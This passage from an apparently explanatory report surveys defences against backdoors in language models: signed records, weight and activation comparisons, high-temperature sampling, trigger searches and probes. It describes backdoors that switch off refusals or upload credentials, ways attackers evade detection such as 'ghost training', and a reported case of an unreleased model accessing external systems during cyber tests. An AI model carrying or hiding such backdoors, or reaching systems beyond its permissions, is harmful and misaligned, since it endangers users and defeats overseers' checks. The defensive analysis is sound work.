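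Any threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, takes on the provider's duties under a separate part of the Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that companies might try to avoid these duties by steering a system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then arguing that the modification was not substantial, even if the effect was the same.

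### Capability levels and planned changes

AI companies' safety frameworks tie new safeguards mainly to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as the ability to open new ones, and it requires safeguards once a model reaches High. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes related practices for EU purposes. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of Anthropic's policy also tied safeguards to capability levels and committed the company to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has chapters on risk reports and their external review.

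Capability levels help match safeguards to dangerous abilities, but a model could gain a backdoor without moving any closer to the next level. For example, an edit that switches off refusals uses knowledge the model already had. An incident can also prompt a review. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. But a hidden policy may cause no incident until someone uses the trigger.

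Medical regulators let manufacturers use a change-control plan, which describes future updates to an AI device and the tests each one must pass. The manufacturer then doesn't need new approval for every update. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that manufacturers record any update that fails its acceptance criteria and not put it into use. Such a plan avoids the main weakness of a size threshold, because even a tiny update has to pass the tests. However, the tests measure performance on expected cases, and a good backdoor doesn't affect that performance.

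*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* proposes that the developer also state in advance how often a training recipe produces a model that fails the criteria. Auditing this took minutes to hours of compute for the recipes the paper examined. The failure rate would be useful when the outcome depends on the random seed, as SilentCall's did, but it too covers only failures that the tests can detect.

### Hashes and signed records

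A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest, often 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the digest, and if the function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same digest. A developer who records the digest of an approved model can therefore detect any later change to the file. This check would detect the one-bit backdoor in an image classifier as easily as a complete retraining. It takes little computing power, raises no false alarms on an intact file and requires no understanding of the model.

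Checking a model file's digest also doesn't show whether the approved file contains a backdoor. Every legitimate update changes the digest, so the developer has to approve a new one. If that update contains a backdoor, the altered file will pass the check.

Signed records trace a model further back, to its data, code and starting weights. Each person or system that handles the model signs a statement of what went in and what came out. Liu and colleagues recommend such records, together with file digests, as the first safeguard against the edits they studied. If someone edited the model between two signed steps, the output of one step would not match the input of the next. An attack could still happen within a signed step, for example through a poisoned web page that the developer faithfully recorded as training data, or through an employee with authority to sign. Goldwasser and colleagues'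 backdoor in the random numbers could also go undetected unless the record covered how the developer generated them.

A valid signature doesn't protect users from a malicious signer. In SilentCall, the attacker is the publisher, so the signature on the backdoored model would be genuine. Pallakonda and colleagues are also concerned about people who compress published models into smaller formats, because many users run only the compressed version. Whoever compresses a model could add a backdoor, and comparing its digest with the original's wouldn't reveal this, because compression changes the digest even when no backdoor is added. Users would need a signed record of the compression, or would have to repeat it themselves and compare the results.

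### Comparing two versions

Once an update has changed the digest legitimately, a defender has to examine the change itself. Pallakonda and colleagues tested whether poisoned fine-tuning moves a model further than clean fine-tuning. They trained a clean counterpart of each backdoored model with the same method and the same benign conversations, leaving out only the poisoned ones. For each weight matrix, they then measured how far the distribution of weight values had moved from the original model, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

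KS = largest gap between the share of old weights below x and the share of new weights below x, over all x

A model's score is the largest KS value in any of its matrices. Another test compared activations on 500 prompts without the trigger, using a form of KL divergence that treats the activations as normally distributed.

| Model | Weights, clean | Weights, poisoned | Activations, clean | Activations, poisoned |
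|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 5,877 | 6,136 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 7,521 | 9,021 |

The poisoned models' weights had moved further at both sizes, even when both models had trained for the same number of steps. The activations differed clearly only for the larger model.

The table also shows a problem with a fixed limit on weight movement. The clean 8B model moved more than four times as far as the poisoned 4B model, so a limit low enough to reject the poisoned model would also have rejected the clean one. The measurement was informative only when compared with that of a clean counterpart. A model hub could train a counterpart if the publisher described the training accurately, but an attacker might not do so. Pallakonda and colleagues didn't test how accurate the description has to be. They also had only one clean model of each size, which is too few to estimate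 a false-positive rate.

This audit would probably miss the smallest direct edits. A change to a share f of the weights in a matrix can't move its KS value by more than f. The single-neuron edit by Liu and colleagues changed one row or column in 8,192 of each affected matrix:

KS ≤ 1 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 0.00012

That is about 4% of the shift that clean fine-tuning caused in Qwen3-4B. Dense edits could be equally hard to detect this way, because small increases and decreases in individual weights nearly cancel out in the overall distribution. If nothing else had changed, subtracting one set of weights from the other, entry by entry, would expose either edit.

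### Looking for the behaviour without an earlier version

Pallakonda and colleagues' second method needs only the finished model. They sampled its replies at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

Raising the sampling temperature T from 1 to 2 makes a token that was a million times less likely than the usual one only a thousand times less likely. A backdoored model therefore occasionally attempts the credential upload even when the trigger is absent. At the lowest temperature, the six backdoored models attempted it on at most 0.6% of ordinary requests. At T = 2, they did so on 2.1% to 4.1%, while the two clean models never did in 12,000 trials at high temperatures. Pallakonda and colleagues flagged any model that attempted the upload in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials at T = 2, and this rule caught all six backdoored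 models and neither clean one.

However, the researchers recognised the upload because they knew the exact command. A defender would need a more general detector of harmful commands, and the researchers didn't test one with this method on other payloads. An attacker could also make the trigger more exact. Reinforcement learning reduced the rate for the smaller model from 3.0% to 2.1%, although it wasn't designed to defeat this test. A direct edit may reveal even less. If it hardly affects the output on an ordinary prompt, raising the temperature produces only what the clean model might have produced anyway.

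Other methods try to reconstruct the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models to test these methods, starting from six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The backdoors stop a model refusing, make it label dangerous prompts as safe, or make its answers negative, either in general or about one person. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model and doesn't know whether it has a backdoor.

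The crudest method worked best. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the suspected behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found one, and instead kept finding generic strings that bypassed the model's safeguards.

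Those results come from favourable conditions. Hughes and colleagues made sure that the trigger was on the list, and inserted every candidate in the position the attacker had used in training. The search needs 3.6 million replies (24,000 × 150) for a one-token trigger, and would need about 86 billion (24,000² × 150) for a two-token trigger. A cryptographic trigger would defeat the search however long the list. The search would also miss a backdoor that responds to a subject instead of a string, such as one that disparages a particular person whenever that person comes up, unless the defender already suspected it.

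False hits were also a problem. In one Llama model, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model that sorted prompts into safe and unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens had the same effect, so its rank did not distinguish it from them. In another Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. A developer could reasonably refuse to release it without finding the trigger.

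The researchers reduced false hits by measuring how strongly the model's internal signal for refusal depends on its weights and input together. A backdoor trigger tends to bypass the usual refusal mechanism, which weakens this dependence, while an ordinary jailbreak mostly leaves it in place. Keeping only tokens that reduced the dependence by at least 20% removed most false hits and few real triggers. The researchers give no error rate for individual models. They also found that backdoors with broader triggers can respond to related inputs they weren't trained on, which gives a searcher more ways to find them. One trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases.

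Hughes and colleagues describe another method from 2026 that extracts memorised poisoned examples directly from the weights. It could avoid the long search, but it assumes that every poisoned prompt starts with the same fixed phrase.

Defenders can also use linear probes, which compare a fixed weighted sum of a model's activations with a cutoff. Anthropic researchers applied probes to sleeper agents in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). The method needs access to the activations, and a probe for imminent misbehaviour can respond only if the input contains the trigger, so it helps more during use than in testing before release. The backdoors in *ToxScreen* often did not follow the internal direction that normally represents the targeted behaviour, so a probe built from ordinary refusals, for example, might miss a backdoor that switches refusals off. Monitoring an agent's actions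 while it runs also works however small the implant was, as long as the monitor can recognise the harmful action.

### Benchmarks and false alarms

The two studies disagree about whether ordinary benchmarks can reveal a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues compared their backdoored and clean models on four tests of truthfulness, bias and safety. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, the 8B models were within 0.3 points of each other, and on one safety test the backdoored models did better. Hughes and colleagues found differences of up to 10% on TruthfulQA. Backdoors that switched off refusals lowered the score, while those that made answers negative raised it. The difference in payloads may explain the disagreement, since a change of tone might affect truthfulness and an extra tool call has little to do with it. Both studies had a clean model trained in the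 same way for comparison, which the defender in *ToxScreen* doesn't have. An unusual score is a reason to investigate, but a normal score is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

The table compares methods for finding implants within one model or in the differences between two versions. The last row covers the detector that Zeng and colleagues built for their edited agents.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result on backdoored models | Result on clean models |
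|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of weights | original model and a clean counterpart | further from the original at both sizes | used as the comparison, so no error rate |
| Activations on ordinary prompts | the same | 20% further at 8B, 4% at 4B | used as the comparison, so no error rate |
| High-temperature sampling | weights and a way to recognise the payload | flagged 6 of 6 | flagged 0 of 2 |
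| One-token search | weights, suspected behaviour, trigger position | trigger first in 14 of 28 cases | no comparable standout token |
| Gradient search | weights and suspected behaviour | no triggers found | no error rate given |
| Unusual neuron weights | weights | flagged 32 of 35 | flagged 3 of 31 |

Only the last row is based on enough clean models to suggest a realistic false-positive rate, about 10%. That rate would be a serious problem for a public hub. If 10 of 100,000 models had a backdoor, the detector would flag about nine of them along with some 9,700 clean ones. A developer with a few dozen updates a year could investigate every alarm, so the test would be much more useful inside a company, if it works on the kind of edit an insider would make.

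### Whether concentrated edits stand out

A developer usually has the version of the model from just before the update, which a hub or an outside auditor may lack. If the only change was a rank-one edit, subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves exactly αuvᵀ, and a standard decomposition recovers the directions u and v. The defender then knows which activations trigger the edit and which way it pushes the output. They can run many texts through the old model and look for those whose activations point along v, instead of trying tokens blindly. The edited layer is often predictable too. In 17 of 18 sessions, the editor used by Liu and colleagues selected the model's last layer, where the exact trigger was easiest to distinguish from similar strings.

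By this reasoning, a concentrated edit is easier for a defender to investigate. An edit to one neuron leaves 6,144 changed numbers to explain instead of a billion. Yet routine summaries would not reveal it, just as they did not reveal the dense edits. Benchmark scores were nearly unchanged, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.43% on average across the 18 edited models. Having the earlier version of the model helps a developer who inspects the difference between the two versions, but hardly helps one who reduces that difference to a single number and compares it with a limit.

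The advantage shrinks if the edit arrives together with real training. Take the earlier edit to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with a norm of 0.41, and suppose the same update includes ordinary training with a norm of 0.82. If the training changes were random, their strongest direction would have a size of about 0.026, and the edit would stand out sixteenfold. But a rank-8 adapter has to fit its whole change into eight directions:

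0.82 ÷ √8 ≈ 0.29 in each direction, if they are equally strong

An edit of 0.41 would then look like another direction of similar size. An attacker could make the edit smaller, but the backdoor would be weaker or less reliable. Developers can avoid this confusion by saving the weights after every step and allowing no direct edits between steps, so that an unauthorised edit would have to appear as a separate change.

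An attacker who controls training can also prepare for comparisons between model versions. Hughes and colleagues tried this with "ghost training", which teaches the backdoor on triggered examples while penalising any change from the original model's activations or output probabilities on clean ones. Backdoors that made answers negative mostly survived. They worked on about 68% of triggered prompts and appeared on about 3% of others, excluding the largest model, whose general abilities collapsed. Backdoors that switched off refusals did much worse, working about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the penalty. Preserving clean behaviour apparently interfered with the changes needed to stop a model refusing. Hughes and colleagues did not measure whether the penalty hid the backdoors from methods that compare versions, so how much the attacker gains remains untested.
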